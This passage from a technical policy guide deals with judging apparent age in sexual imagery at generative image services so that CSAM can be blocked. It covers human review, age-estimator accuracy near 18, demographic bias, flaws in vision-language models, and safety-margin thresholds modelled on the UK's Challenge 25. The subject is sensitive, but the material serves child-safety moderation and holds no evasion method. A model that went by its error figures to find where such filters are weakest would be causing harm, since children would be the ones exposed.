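The guide recommends automated screening followed by human review. Classifiers score each file for signs of CSAM, and other tools compare it with lists of known abuse images. Reviewers then check the flagged files and examine age more closely if they doubt that the person in apparent CSAM is a child. Some companies use the software's confidence score to decide which files reviewers see first, but never use it alone to decide someone's age.

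The guide lists several kinds of evidence for judging age, without ranking them. Reviewers compare the person's physical development with written guidelines for each age bracket. They also look for objects or slang typical of an age group in that region, and for signs that someone has used AI to alter the picture. Account information can help, but reviewers working from a queue usually can't see it. Reviewers should also know that apparent age varies between ethnic groups, because people may misjudge the ages of those from groups other than their own.

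If a reviewer is still unsure, the platform should err on the side of caution. But TP also warns that false positives can do "real harm to users" and says police want platforms to assess age more accurately before sending reports. A generative service can address both concerns by refusing doubtful pictures and reporting only the clearer cases.

Some of this evidence is worth less when the person is synthetic. Aylo requires identity checks for everyone who uploads or performs, but a generated figure has no identity to check. A child-sized bicycle in a photograph suggests that a real child was there, whereas in a generated image it appears only because the user asked for it or the model added it. The bicycle can still affect how old observers think the figure is, but it isn't independent evidence about a real person.

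The guide's method of quality control has the same limitation. A manager compiles a "golden set" of files with agreed answers and compares reviewers' decisions with it. If the files show real people whose ages the company knows, this comparison can reveal a mistake that every reviewer makes. For invented people, the answers are only the compiler's opinion, so a company should include real people in the set even if its reviewers will mostly see invented ones.

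### How accurate people are near 18

TP considers it difficult for both software and reviewers to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, but gives no error rate for reviewers. The working group found little research to draw on, and published evidence on how well people judge ages 14 to 22 remains thin. Broader comparisons between people and software conflict. The guide quotes research that found AI "even less accurate and more biased than human observers", with both overestimating the age of smiling faces. *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age* (Novikov, Vranka and colleagues, 2025) states that modern software is generally more accurate than people, and cites a comparison in which Amazon's system did better in 9 of 12 demographic categories. Both findings could be right, since they concern different systems, but neither is specifically about the late teens.

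Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than accuracy. For *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers separately judged whether each of 10,000 images showed anyone under 18. After discussing their differences, they still disagreed about 63 images. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

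The reported kappa appears to describe agreement after the discussion, since 63 disagreements in 10,000 would produce a kappa of 0.98 with this mix of images. It is also an average over a set in which most images were probably easy. If 200 of the images had shown people close to 18, and the two researchers had disagreed about 30% of those, those images would account for 60 of the 63 disagreements. A very high kappa is compatible with poor agreement at the ages that matter most.

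A company that tests a panel of reviewers on photographs of real people gets better evidence if the photographs show people aged 14 to 22. It should record each reviewer's first answer before any discussion and calculate errors separately for each year of age.

### Why puberty staging can't establish an age

Reviewers often use the Tanner scale as a reference for physical development, according to TP. The scale divides puberty into five stages, from no visible development to adult development. Doctors use it to record a patient's progress through puberty, which is not a measure of age.

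Healthy children go through puberty at different ages, so two people at the same stage may be several years apart in age. Many people reach the final stage well before 18 and then remain in it, so someone at that stage could be 16 or 30. The scale therefore can't help distinguish an older teenager from a young adult. A reviewer also has to judge from one picture, whatever its lighting, pose and editing, while a doctor examines the patient in person.

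Reviewers can still use staging to refuse a sexual picture of a figure with no signs of puberty, without naming an exact age. Such a figure looks like a child, although adults with rare medical conditions can also lack these signs. Adult development, however, should never count as proof that a person is over 18. In a synthetic figure, it doesn't even show that a body went through puberty, because the generator can combine an adult body with a child's face.

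### How an age estimator works

An age estimator usually uses a detector to find each face in a picture and a second model to estimate an age from the face's pixels. Developers train the second model on photographs labeled with ages, adjusting it to bring its estimates as close to the labels as possible. Some estimators also use the rest of the body, which helps when the face is small or turned away.

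The second model can be a regression model, which outputs a number such as 19.4, or a classification model, which assigns a probability to each of several age classes. If one class runs from 15 to 20, the output can't show whether the person is under 18, so a developer who wants to apply an age rule needs a class boundary at 18. Kireev and colleagues found that some public datasets lack one.

The usual measure of accuracy is *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the estimated age and the actual age, ignoring direction. For *n* people with estimates *e* and actual ages *a*, it is

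MAE = (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + … + |eₙ − aₙ|) / n

If an estimator puts three 17-year-olds at 14, 17 and 20, its errors are −3, 0 and +3 years. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 2 years, and the *mean error*, which keeps them, is zero. The two mistakes are very different for an age rule, because only the estimate of 20 misses a minor.

### From an estimate to a yes or no

To decide whether a face counts as a minor's, the service compares the estimated age with a threshold, which might be 18 or, with a safety margin, higher. If the estimator outputs a range, the service must also choose which part of the range to compare. Kireev and colleagues tried two rules on Amazon's estimator, which gives a lower and an upper age for each face. One rule uses the lower age and the other uses the midpoint. With a threshold of 18, a face with a range of 16 to 24 counts as a minor's under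 the first rule but as an adult's under the second, because the midpoint is 20.

If several people appear, both rules use the youngest face. This is right for a ban on sexual content about minors, since one minor is enough to break it. But each additional adult adds another chance of a mistake, so a service will wrongly refuse lawful group pictures more often than pictures of one adult. If an estimator wrongly puts 10% of adults below the threshold, and its errors are independent, a picture of five adults has a 41% chance of being wrongly refused.

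The estimator may also fail to find a face. In the experiment by Kireev and colleagues, the software then labeled the image "no child". It found no face in 15.5% of the images that showed children, so no threshold could have raised its detection rate above 84.5%. TP adds that faces are uncommon in CSAM, so a filter that relies on them may miss a larger share of CSAM than of ordinary pictures.

A generative service should not treat a missing age estimate as "adult". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests age estimators, counts images without an estimate separately. NIST's *innovatrics 003* (2026), a results page for one estimator, reports their share as the "failure to process" rate. A service should likewise have a third outcome, "no estimate", besides "minor" and "adult". For a sexual picture, that outcome should lead to a refusal or a human review, just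 as a reviewer's "can't tell" should count as a vote for under 18.

### How accurate estimators are near 18

NIST's evaluation is the best independent source of accuracy figures. It is open indefinitely to software from developers in any country. The best mean absolute error in 2014 was 4.3 years, according to NIST. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had fallen to 3.1 years by 2024 on the same visa photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* puts the best result at 2.3 years after NIST's update of 6 November 2026, again on photographs from Mexican visa applications.

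Estimators do better with teenagers than with adults. In the November results, the three best estimators for ages 13 to 17 had errors of 1.45, 1.47 and 1.59 years, while the best for ages 18 to 64 had an error of 2.6 years. Picture quality also matters a lot. In the 2024 tests of people aged 18 to 24, one estimator had an error of 2.7 years on police mugshots and 4.5 years on webcam pictures from border crossings.

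An average error of 1.45 years is large compared with the one-year gap between 17 and 18. The table shows what an error of that size would imply if errors followed a bell curve. In the first column of results, the estimator is equally likely to guess too old or too young. In the second, its guesses are just as scattered but one year too old on average. "Wrong" means that the estimate falls on the other side of 18 from the true age.

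| Exact actual age | Wrong, if the estimator has no lean | Wrong, if it guesses one year too old on average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5% | 14% |
| 16 | 14% | 29% |
| 17 | 29% | 50% |
| 19 | 29% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% |
| 21 | 5% | 1% |

If the service overestimates ages by an average of one year, its mean absolute error rises only from 1.45 to about 1.7 years, but the share of 17-year-olds it classifies as adults rises from 29% to 50%. A company that compares products only by mean absolute error could easily choose the worse one for its purpose.

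Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that in NIST's August 2026 results, age estimators tended to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. ROC-002 and Yoti-004, two of the most accurate estimators overall, markedly overestimated teenagers' ages. Part of the cause is probably statistical. When a face's age is hard to tell, a model trained to minimise its average error will guess closer to the middle of the ages in its training data, which is older than a teenager.

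NIST's terms for the two errors can confuse readers from content moderation. NIST tests whether a person is old enough to pass, so it calls it a false positive when an estimator accepts someone under age. A filter that looks for minors would call the same mistake a false negative, or a missed minor. Someone who copies a "false positive rate" from NIST's results into a report on content filters may reverse its meaning.

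These figures also don't transfer directly to generated images. NIST uses visa, immigration, border and arrest photographs of real people, most of them facing the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues didn't measure the effect of cosmetics or disguises. Companies' own tests have similar limits. TP cites a figure of 1.4 years for ages 13 to 17, which the supplier Yoti published in 2023. NIST's best result, from more than three years later, is slightly worse, but the two aren't directly comparable because Yoti and NIST tested different photographs.

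### Errors by sex and region of birth

Estimators are generally more accurate for men than for women. Novikov and colleagues report that this was true of every participant in NIST's evaluation and suggest that cosmetics may be one reason. Their company makes an estimator that NIST has tested.

The size of the gap depends on the software. One NIST test uses border photographs to measure how often an estimator judges someone under 18 to be 25 or older. Biometric Update reports that in the November results, Intellicheck's software did this for 0.2% of males and 0.3% of females, while Shufti's did it for 2.9% of males and 13.8% of females. A single error rate for both sexes would hide this difference. Much sexual imagery depicts women and girls, so a service using an estimator like Shufti's would have its weakest protection where it was most needed.

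Estimators' errors also vary with region of birth. In the August results, the leading estimators tended to judge people born in East Africa too old, and people born in Eastern Europe too young or about right. Biometric Update reports that among 24-year-olds in immigration photographs, 70% of East African men received an estimate of at least 25, averaged across estimators, compared with 51% of Eastern European women. An unbiased test would have accepted similar shares of both groups.

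Even the most consistent estimator in the November results had a spread of 2.0 years, the average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest estimates relative to their true age. Suppose its estimates were a year too high for one group and a year too low for another. Under the assumptions behind the table above, a filter with a threshold of 18 would miss 50% of 17-year-olds in the first group and 14% in the second. It would also wrongly refuse far more young adults in the second group. Changing the threshold for everyone would reduce one of these problems but worsen the other.

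These comparisons group people by region of birth, not skin tone. NIST regards region as a strong indicator of ethnicity, but people from one region vary in skin tone, and the differences might also come from lighting, facial structure or gaps in the training data. The regional figures are good evidence that estimators perform unequally across groups, but weak evidence that skin tone is the cause. A company that wants to know whether darker-skinned girls get less protection has to test with photographs that differ in skin tone within the same region and age group.

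### Asking a vision-language model

A developer can also ask a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts both pictures and text, how old someone looks instead of using a specialised estimator. This takes little work and can be very accurate. But *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that these models sometimes take an "identity shortcut", in which they recognise the person and give a memorised age instead of judging the face. Google's Gemma 3, for example, estimated the actor Will Smith's age as 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32.

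To estimate the shortcut's effect, the researchers compared six models with MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator whose training data probably contained few celebrities. They measured how much more each model differed from MiVOLO on pictures of celebrities whom the model had correctly recognised than on random pictures from a celebrity dataset. The extra difference was 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.16 for Gemma 3, and less than half a year for the other four. One of those four, Qwen 3.5, showed almost no extra difference, but the researchers think it used the shortcut on nearly every celebrity picture, recognised or not, which would make the comparison useless for that model.

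The shortcut also affects people who aren't famous. The researchers collected 200 pictures from a video platform, all newer than the models' training data, and examined each model's internal activity while it estimated an age. For Qwen 3.5, nearly 18% of the pictures produced activity typical of recognising someone. The figure was about 11% for Gemma 4 and 1% or less for two other models. The models couldn't have learned to recognise these people, so they presumably misidentified them as someone else.

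Instructing a model to ignore the person's identity made no significant difference. Adjusting the model's internal activity worked better. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's average activity for people it recognized and for people it didn't. When the model processed a new picture, they shifted its activity by three times that difference, towards the "unrecognized" side. This reduced the mean absolute error by 10.8% on average and by about 25% in the best case, but slightly increased it in two of the ten comparisons. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

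If a user uploads a photograph of a well-known actress at 15, a vision-language model that recognises her may output her present age, and a content filter that relies on the model may then treat a real minor as an adult. An invented girl who resembles an adult celebrity could cause the same mistake. A company that uses such a model should therefore test it on childhood photographs of famous adults and use a specialised age estimator as a second check.

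It should also be wary of public test results, because many popular test sets consist mainly of celebrities. Imgrund and colleagues found that most of the models' estimates stayed unusually stable when they blurred or distorted pictures of celebrities the models could identify, apparently because the models still recognised the faces. The estimates changed much more for unfamiliar faces. Even the best model in their experiments had an average error of 5.2 years on a set of photographs of non-celebrities. That set covers a wide range of ages, so the result isn't comparable with NIST's figures for teenagers, but it gives no reason to trust such a model near 18.

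### When a generator misses the requested age

A service could worry less about judging apparent age if image generators reliably drew people at the age a user requested. Novikov and colleagues tested whether they do, using 12,960 requests for realistic portraits that covered 212 nationalities, both sexes and 30 different ages from 10 to 78. They gave each request to three image generators and ran the results through two age estimators, MiVOLO and their company's own JAM. The table shows the average difference, in years, between the requested and the estimated age.

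| Generator | MiVOLO | JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Flux | 5.3 | 4.7 |

For requested ages of 10 to 19, the average difference between JAM's age estimate and the requested age was 1.9 years with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.8 years with Flux. With those two generators, JAM estimated about 2% to 3% of the figures to be more than 11 years younger than requested, and 3% to 5% to be more than 11 years older.

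A service that allows adult sexual content can't assume that changing "19" to "23" in a user's request will produce a clearly adult figure. For Flux, the correlation between requested and estimated age was 0.83 for ages 10 to 19 but only 0.38 for ages 20 to 29, so asking for a slightly older adult did little to make the figure look older.

The mismatches also varied by gender and region. JAM estimated Flux's male figures to be 2.2 years older than requested on average and its female figures 0.7 years older. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, female figures came out 1.1 years younger than requested and male figures 0.3 years younger. With Epic Realism, figures from African countries came out about two years younger than requested, and those from Asian countries 2.6 years younger. The researchers report that these biases were more pronounced than the same estimator's biases on real faces.

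If a user requests a 19-year-old and the estimator outputs 16, the generator may have drawn a figure who looks 16, or the estimator may have misjudged one who looks 19. The two estimators rank the generators in the same order but disagree about the size of the gap between requested and estimated ages, and no panel of people judged the same pictures. The experiment therefore shows that requested and estimated ages often differ, but not how often an ordinary observer would see a minor in a picture meant to show an adult. The three generators are also no longer current, and newer ones may follow a requested age more closely.

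### What an estimate means when nobody has a birth date

Novikov and colleagues treat the requested age as the "ground truth", the correct answer for measuring errors, because a synthetic person has no other age on record. That is reasonable for a study of whether generators follow instructions, but in a content rule it would make declared age the deciding criterion again. A figure who looked 16 would count as 19 because the user had typed "19", and an estimator that flagged her would be marked wrong.

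An estimate of 20 for a real 17-year-old is wrong by three years, but an invented face has no true age, so an estimate for it can only be compared with observers' judgments. A company that publishes an "accuracy" figure for synthetic people should therefore say who the observers were and how it combined their answers, because a different panel could change the figure even if the software stayed the same.

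An estimator trained on actual ages still provides some information about an invented face, because its output is roughly the average age of the people in its training data who look similar. But that average can be misleading. Suppose 100 people in the training data closely resemble the figure, of whom 40 were 17 and 60 were 22. Their average age is 20, so a regression model would output an adult age even though 40% of them were minors. A classification model with a boundary at 18 could output the 40% directly, which is more useful for deciding whether to refuse.

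That percentage depends on whose photographs the developer collected. If the developer added photographs of another 100 similar-looking 22-year-olds to the training data, the share of minors would fall from 40% to 20%, even though the invented face had not changed. For real people, a developer can correct for this by matching the training data to the ages of the people who will use the service. Invented people have no such population to match, so the developer has to choose one.

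### Which labels to train on

The criterion a rule uses determines what a classifier's training labels should be. For photographs of real people, the best label is the actual age. For synthetic people, a service whose rule depends on apparent age needs age estimates from observers. These labels can differ a lot. A photograph of a 24-year-old performer who looks 16 would be labeled 24 by actual age and about 16 by observers.

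An estimator that predicts actual age more accurately might even be worse at judging how old synthetic people look. With enough training, a model may learn to use fine details of skin or bone structure that ordinary viewers don't notice. Those details can help it estimate the age of a young-looking 24-year-old performer correctly. In a generated picture, they are by-products of the image model, and relying on them could lead the estimator to classify a figure as an adult when most people would see a child.

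Kireev and colleagues' labelling rules are a good starting point. Annotators judged apparent age from the image alone, without searching for the person's real age. They marked an image as showing a child if they thought this more likely than not, and applied the same rule to photographs and drawn figures, though drawings raise other problems. But the researchers excluded from their tests the 63 images on which they still disagreed. Those images are the most informative for an age rule because they show where observers disagree.

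A company should keep these images and record how the votes split. If three of ten observers put a figure under 18, the label should be 30%, not "adult". A model trained on these labels can learn to predict how observers would split on a new image, and the company can decide how much disagreement it will accept. Observers should also estimate the figure's age in years, so the company can change its threshold later without relabeling the images.

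Panels are expensive, while photographs with known birth dates are plentiful. A practical compromise is to train an estimator on real faces, then adjust it with a smaller set of generated faces labelled by a panel. The company should separately report the estimator's errors on the real faces and its disagreement with observers on the generated ones. None of these pictures needs to be sexual. TP describes how a developer can train a detector for sexual content on adult pornography and harmless pictures, train age estimation on pictures of people of all ages, and combine the two. However, the age estimator may perform differently on sexual images, because their poses and framing are unlike those of the ordinary portraits in its training data.

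A company should not use the ages in prompts as labels for generated pictures, even though they are the easiest labels to get. If a generator tends to draw 19-year-olds who look 16, an estimator trained on those pictures and prompts will learn to classify faces that look 16 as 19. It will then pass the images that the output check was supposed to catch, and its measured accuracy will look excellent because the test labels contain the same mistake.

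## Set a safety margin above 18

If a service refuses only when the estimated age is below 18, ordinary estimation errors will make it accept many figures who look 17. It can reduce that number by refusing below a higher estimated age, such as 21 or 25. The gap between 18 and the higher age is the *safety margin*. The drawback is that the service will also refuse many figures who look like young adults of 20 or 22.

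### The under-25 rule in shops and advertising

British shops have used a margin like this for years. Selling alcohol to anyone under 18 is illegal in the UK, but cashiers can't reliably judge who is 18. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group's *Challenge 25* describes a scheme in which cashiers ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Scotland requires the scheme wherever alcohol is sold under licence, while in England and Wales it is one way to meet a legal duty to have an age policy.

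Retailers introduced Challenge 21 in 2006 and raised the threshold to 25 in 2009, according to the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group's *About Challenge 25*. The legal age stayed at 18. The trade association WSTA says the threshold went up because sales to minors were still too high and shop workers wanted "a higher margin of error".

A 22-year-old customer loses little under this scheme. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group's *Challenge 25 Training Portal* tells staff that the sale can go ahead if the ID shows an age of at least 18. The margin only determines who has to show ID. An invented person has no ID, so a generative service that copies the margin refuses requests where a shop would ask for proof.

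UK advertising rules are a closer precedent because they concern the people in a picture. *The CAP Code Alcohol*, published by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), allows an alcohol advertisement to show someone drinking or in a prominent role only if they are at least 25 and look it. A 30-year-old model who looks 22 can't appear in either role, even with proof of age. Gambling advertisements have a similar rule, and CMS Law-Now's *The ASA rules that freebetsdotcom Instagram post is socially irresponsible* (2023) reports that the ASA applied it to a post featuring the footballer Mason Mount, who was 24.

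The rules have some exceptions. An alcohol advertisement may show people under 25 at a family celebration if they are obviously not drinking. ASA's *Snapshot Report U25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* quotes another exception, which allows a page where people can place bets to show a young athlete who is the subject of the bet.

Context can also count against an advertiser. ASA's *Alcohol featuring under 25s* describes a cider advertisement that broke the rule because viewers would infer that its characters were university students, who are typically under 25. A generative service shouldn't apply its margin to settings in this way. The margin exists to correct errors in judging age from looks, and a university setting doesn't make a face harder to judge. Applying a margin of 25 to settings would exclude almost every university student character, though most university students are adults.

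### Which services publish a margin

None of the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, JanitorAI and RM11 sets a minimum apparent age above 18. RM11 comes closest, because it may remove content that "appears age-ambiguous", which implies a margin of unknown size. Its ban on presenting characters as teenagers also rules out declared ages of 18 and 19, which is in effect a two-year margin. TP reports no single industry standard for judging the age of people in pictures, and it advises erring on the side of caution without giving a number. Companies may well use a number internally, but outsiders can't check it.

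Margins are more common in checks on users. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, says in its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* that a company offering UK users a generator designed to make pornography has to check that those users are adults. If the company estimates age from users' faces, Ofcom expects it to set a "challenge age" above 18 and run a second check on anyone estimated to be younger than that. Ofcom treats an inappropriately low challenge age as non-compliance.

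Ofcom doesn't prescribe a challenge age. In its example, testing shows a significant risk of overestimating a 17-year-old's age by seven years, to 24, so the challenge age should be 25. Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites* reports that Yoti, which sells age estimators, objected to letting each platform choose its own threshold.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers 32 services, 29 of which estimated age from faces. Just under two-thirds of those 29 applied a challenge age, which ranged from 20 to 25 and was most often 21. The sample isn't representative, and Ofcom withheld the names of the services.

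### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose an estimator's output equals a person's age plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, and the service accepts an estimate of at least *T*. A person aged *a* is then accepted with probability

P(accepted) = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / *s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For a 17-year-old, this is the chance of a missed minor. For an adult, the chance of a wrong refusal is Φ((*T* − *a*) / *s*). If the person is synthetic, *a* is the average age that observers ascribe to the figure, and *s* describes how far the estimator strays from that average.

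The table uses an *s* of 4 years. These are illustrative figures, not measurements of any product.

| Threshold | 17-year-old missed | 19-year-old refused | 22-year-old refused | 30-year-old refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 40% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 16% | 69% | 40% | 1% |
| 25 | 2.3% | 93% | 77% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 cuts the share of 17-year-olds the service misses from two in five to about one in 44. It also makes the service refuse more than three-quarters of 22-year-olds and about one in nine 30-year-olds.

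The margin a service needs depends on how accurate its estimator is. To miss no more than 2.3% of 17-year-olds, a service has to set its threshold two standard deviations above 17, which is 25 when *s* is 4 and 21 when *s* is 2. To miss no more than 1% when *s* is 4, it needs a threshold of about 26.

### Where the bell curve misleads

The formula leaves out bias, which many estimators have. Suppose an estimator guesses two years too old for one ethnic group and two years too young for another. With a threshold of 25 and *s* at 4, it misses 6.7% of 17-year-olds in the group it judges too old and 0.6% in the group it judges too young. Raising the threshold to 27 would cut the 6.7% to 2.3%, but the company would then refuse 96% of 22-year-olds in the group judged too young. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require the company to classify every figure by ethnicity first, which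 adds another source of error.

Test results confirm that the protection from a threshold of 25 varies by estimator. In NIST's tests of May 2024, the share of people under 18 whom estimators put at 25 or older ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. With *s* at 4, an estimator would have to guess more than six years too old on average to reach 35%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in a later NIST update was 1.7%. A company can use measured error rates instead of relying on the bell curve, because NIST's results pages, such as *daon 001*, plot each estimator's rates against the threshold.

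Some errors are too large for any reasonable margin to catch. Imgrund and colleagues found that the errors of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, clustered around two values on photographs of non-celebrities, perhaps because the models sometimes mistook the person for someone else. Suppose a model makes this mistake with 5% of 17-year-olds and estimates their age at about 40. The service then misses about 7% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25 and still misses 5% at a threshold of 30. A wider margin would mostly add wrong refusals, so the service needs a different estimator or a second one.

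Repeated requests weaken a margin too. If each picture of a figure who looks 17 has an independent 2.3% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 21% after ten pictures and 50% after thirty. To keep the chance over ten pictures at 2.3%, the service would need a threshold of about 28. Some services in Ofcom's sample limit how often a user may retry an age check or impose a waiting period. A generative service can likewise count refusals across an account and stop accepting sexual requests after several refusals.

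### Choosing the threshold from the cost of each error

The table shows the trade-off in raising the threshold but can't establish whether it is worthwhile. Suppose that for every 1,000 sexual images of figures who look 17, a service's users request 20,000 of figures who look 22. With *s* at 4, raising the threshold from 21 to 25 stops about 136 more images of figures who look 17 and refuses about 7,440 more of figures who look 22, or about 55 extra wrong refusals for each extra minor caught. A company that prefers 25 to 21 is therefore implicitly treating one missed minor as at least 55 times as bad as one wrongly flagged adult.

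The company can also start from the costs. Let *k* again be how many times worse a missed minor is than a wrong refusal, and let *r* be the number of requested figures who look 17 for each one who looks 22, here 1/20. At the best threshold, a slightly higher one would add exactly as much cost in wrong refusals as it would save in missed minors. Solving for that point gives

*T* = 19.5 + (*s*² / 5) × ln(*k* × *r*)

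where 19.5 is the midpoint between 17 and 22, 5 is the difference between them and ln is the natural logarithm.

| A missed minor is this many times as bad | Best threshold if *s* = 4 | Best threshold if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 24.7 | 20.8 |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | 22.6 |

Real requests cover every apparent age, so a company would replace the two ages with the full range in its own traffic. It would also have to estimate *r*. The rarer figures who look 17 are, the more requests it would wrongly refuse for each one it correctly caught. The two-age version still shows why the estimator's accuracy matters. Two people who disagree tenfold about *k* would want thresholds more than seven years apart with the weaker estimator, but less than two years apart with the better one.

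The company can get *s* and *r* from testing, but *k* is a value judgment. It depends on how much weight the company gives to preventing harms to children and to not refusing adults. Some of those harms are disputed when the figure is invented. The same company can reasonably use different values of *k* for different requests. A photograph of a real person justifies a much higher *k* than an invented figure, because a real child may be the victim. A non-sexual picture needs no margin.

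Value judgments can still be written down. A company could publish something like this:

We refuse realistic sexual images of invented people whose estimated age is under 25. We chose 25 over 21 because we accept up to 55 wrong refusals to stop one image of a figure who looks 17. In our latest test, the current estimator missed 2.3% of figures who look 17 overall and 6.7% in the group where it performed worst. We repeat the test and review the threshold whenever we change the estimator.

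Publishing the threshold would let critics argue that 55 is too low, or that a miss rate of 6.7% for one group is unacceptable. They can't challenge a promise to act on "reasonable doubt" in the same way, because two moderators can interpret those words as very different thresholds. Publishing the number carries little risk, since users don't see the estimator's output.

### What a second check can do

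In a shop, an estimate below the margin leads to an ID check, which is far more accurate than a cashier's glance. A generative service could send pictures with estimates between 18 and 25 to human reviewers instead of refusing them all. This would help adults, but it would also remove much of the protection.

Suppose reviewers see every picture the estimator puts below 25 and wrongly accept 20% of figures who look 17. The estimator puts 2.3% of those figures at 25 or above and sends the other 97.7% to the reviewers, so the service wrongly accepts about 22%. That is worse than refusing below 21 with no reviewers. If the reviewers wrongly accepted only 1%, the total would be about 3.3%. A company should let reviewers overrule the margin only after it has measured how often they accept figures who look 17. Until then, limiting them to appeals is safer.

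### The objection from young adults

A 22-year-old woman can vote, marry and sign contracts. A service that refuses three-quarters of the figures who look her age seems to treat her as a child, and it has no legal reason to choose 25 in particular.

The line also moves when the company changes its software, and a more accurate estimator can increase refusals of young adults. Suppose a company replaces an estimator whose *s* is 4 with one whose *s* is 2 and leaves the threshold at 25. It now misses almost no 17-year-olds, but it refuses 93% of figures who look 22, up from 77%, because the new estimator places them below 25 more consistently. If the company lowers the threshold to 21, it again misses 2.3% of 17-year-olds but refuses only 31% of figures who look 22. The service then accepts some pictures it refused the month before.

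A company can answer the complaint about moving lines fairly well by committing to a maximum miss rate or a value of *k* and setting the threshold from each estimator's test results. The same rule would then justify each new threshold. Fixing the threshold at 25 permanently would be worse for users, because they would never benefit from better software.

The complaint about being treated as a child is partly about how the company describes the refusal. A cashier who asks for ID isn't accusing the customer of being 16. The company can likewise say it isn't sure the figure looks adult, without claiming the figure is a minor. For the same reason, an estimate inside the margin isn't grounds for a ban or a report to NCMEC.

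A defender of the margin can also argue that users lose little when the person is synthetic, because they can still get a picture of someone who looks 35. This is persuasive for most realistic sexual images of invented people, since losing some choice among adult faces is minor compared with the risk of producing a sexual image of what looks like a child. But the loss grows with the margin. A threshold of 18 refuses hardly any figures who look 30, while a threshold of 25 refuses one in nine. The margin also extends the unfairness that affects adults who look under 18 to everyone who looks under 25.

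The reply fails when the picture shows a real adult. If a 23-year-old performer wants to edit her own photographs, a refusal prevents her from using her own image, even though she could prove her age in a minute. Her case resembles the shop's, so the margin should lead to a request for proof of age.

*Services and public functions*, a schedule to the UK's Equality Act 2010, protects a business from an age discrimination claim if it turns away a customer who looks younger than the age on a displayed warning and fails to produce ID. The exception covers services that are illegal to provide to people under a certain age, so it may not protect an image-editing service. But it suggests that a safety margin is easier to justify when adults can get past it by proving their age.

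For real people, a service therefore needs two age cutoffs, one at 18 and one at the higher threshold. If the estimated age falls between them, the service should accept ID, provided it can confirm that the ID belongs to the person in the picture. If the person appears to be under 18, ID may not be enough, because Canadian and Australian law can cover a picture of an adult who looks like a minor.

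We mostly don't know how many real adults these margins turn away. Ofcom asked its 32 services about appeals against their age checks, and only six supplied the number they had upheld. A company that doesn't count successful appeals has to guess how many adults its threshold wrongly excludes when weighing that against how many minors it lets through.

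## Apply the rule to drawn and stylised characters

A service can set a safety margin only if it knows how large its age estimator's errors are. It usually doesn't know this for *stylised depictions* (drawn, animated or otherwise non-photorealistic figures), and some estimators give no age for them at all. Human reviewers have trouble too, because artists often give adult characters features that make a real person look young.

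### Why drawn adults look young

Children have larger heads for their bodies than adults do, with large round eyes and small noses. *Designing Animated Characters for Children of Different Ages* (Carter, Mahler and colleagues, 2016) explains that animators exaggerate these proportions in their characters. Real adults with larger eyes also look younger, so a drawn adult with enormous eyes can easily pass for a teenager.

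A drawn character's proportions often reflect the age of the audience as well as the age of the character. Carter and colleagues measured the main characters of 19 computer-animated films and programmes, and found that heads and eyes were larger in the ones made for younger children. The correlation between relative head size and recommended viewing age was −0.72. Part of this may be because programmes for younger viewers have younger characters. But a grandfather in a cartoon for four-year-olds may have a large head just because every character in it does.

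Soft features in anime (Japanese-style animation) partly reflect fashion. *From Pixels to Personas* (Liu, Pei and Zhu, 2026) analysed over 126,000 character portraits and found that softer or sexualised female features had become more prominent since the 2000s. It also found that the target audience had shifted over the decades from children towards teenagers and young adults. A soft face is therefore weaker evidence of youth in anime than in a photograph, though it doesn't make the character an adult.

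Reviewers also need to separate cuteness from age. *The impact of baby schema on perceived attractiveness, beauty, and cuteness* studied real faces aged 18 to 24 and found that eye size and forehead proportions affected how cute a face seemed, while perceived age did not. The narrow age range may explain part of this result. Still, a company should ask its reviewers how old a character looks rather than whether it looks "childlike", because they may answer the second question by judging style.

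### How estimators perform on drawings

Some suppliers don't estimate age for drawings. According to Sightengine's *Age Estimation & Minor Detection*, the company's model gives an age only for real faces and lists drawings, animations, 3D renders and obviously AI-generated faces separately, without an age. This is less misleading than a meaningless number, but a developer who treats a missing age as "no minor found" would let every drawn child through.

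Other tools fail to estimate age because they don't find the face. Szasz, Harrison and colleagues, in *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books*, ran several face detectors on award-winning picture books and novels. Google's general detector found 2,957 faces, while one the researchers had trained on illustrations found 22,198. In a separate test on illustrations, about 93% of the second detector's detections were faces, but it missed 23% of the faces present.

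The same researchers tested age classification on 280 faces from a collection in which 78% of the faces were illustrated. They compared the models' answers with labels from three human raters.

| Model's training data | Correct on child or adult | Correct on five age groups |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, a set of photographs | 73.4% | 56.5% |
| Faces from children's books | 71.8% | 59.3% |
| UTKFace, another set of photographs | 66.1% | 29.4% |

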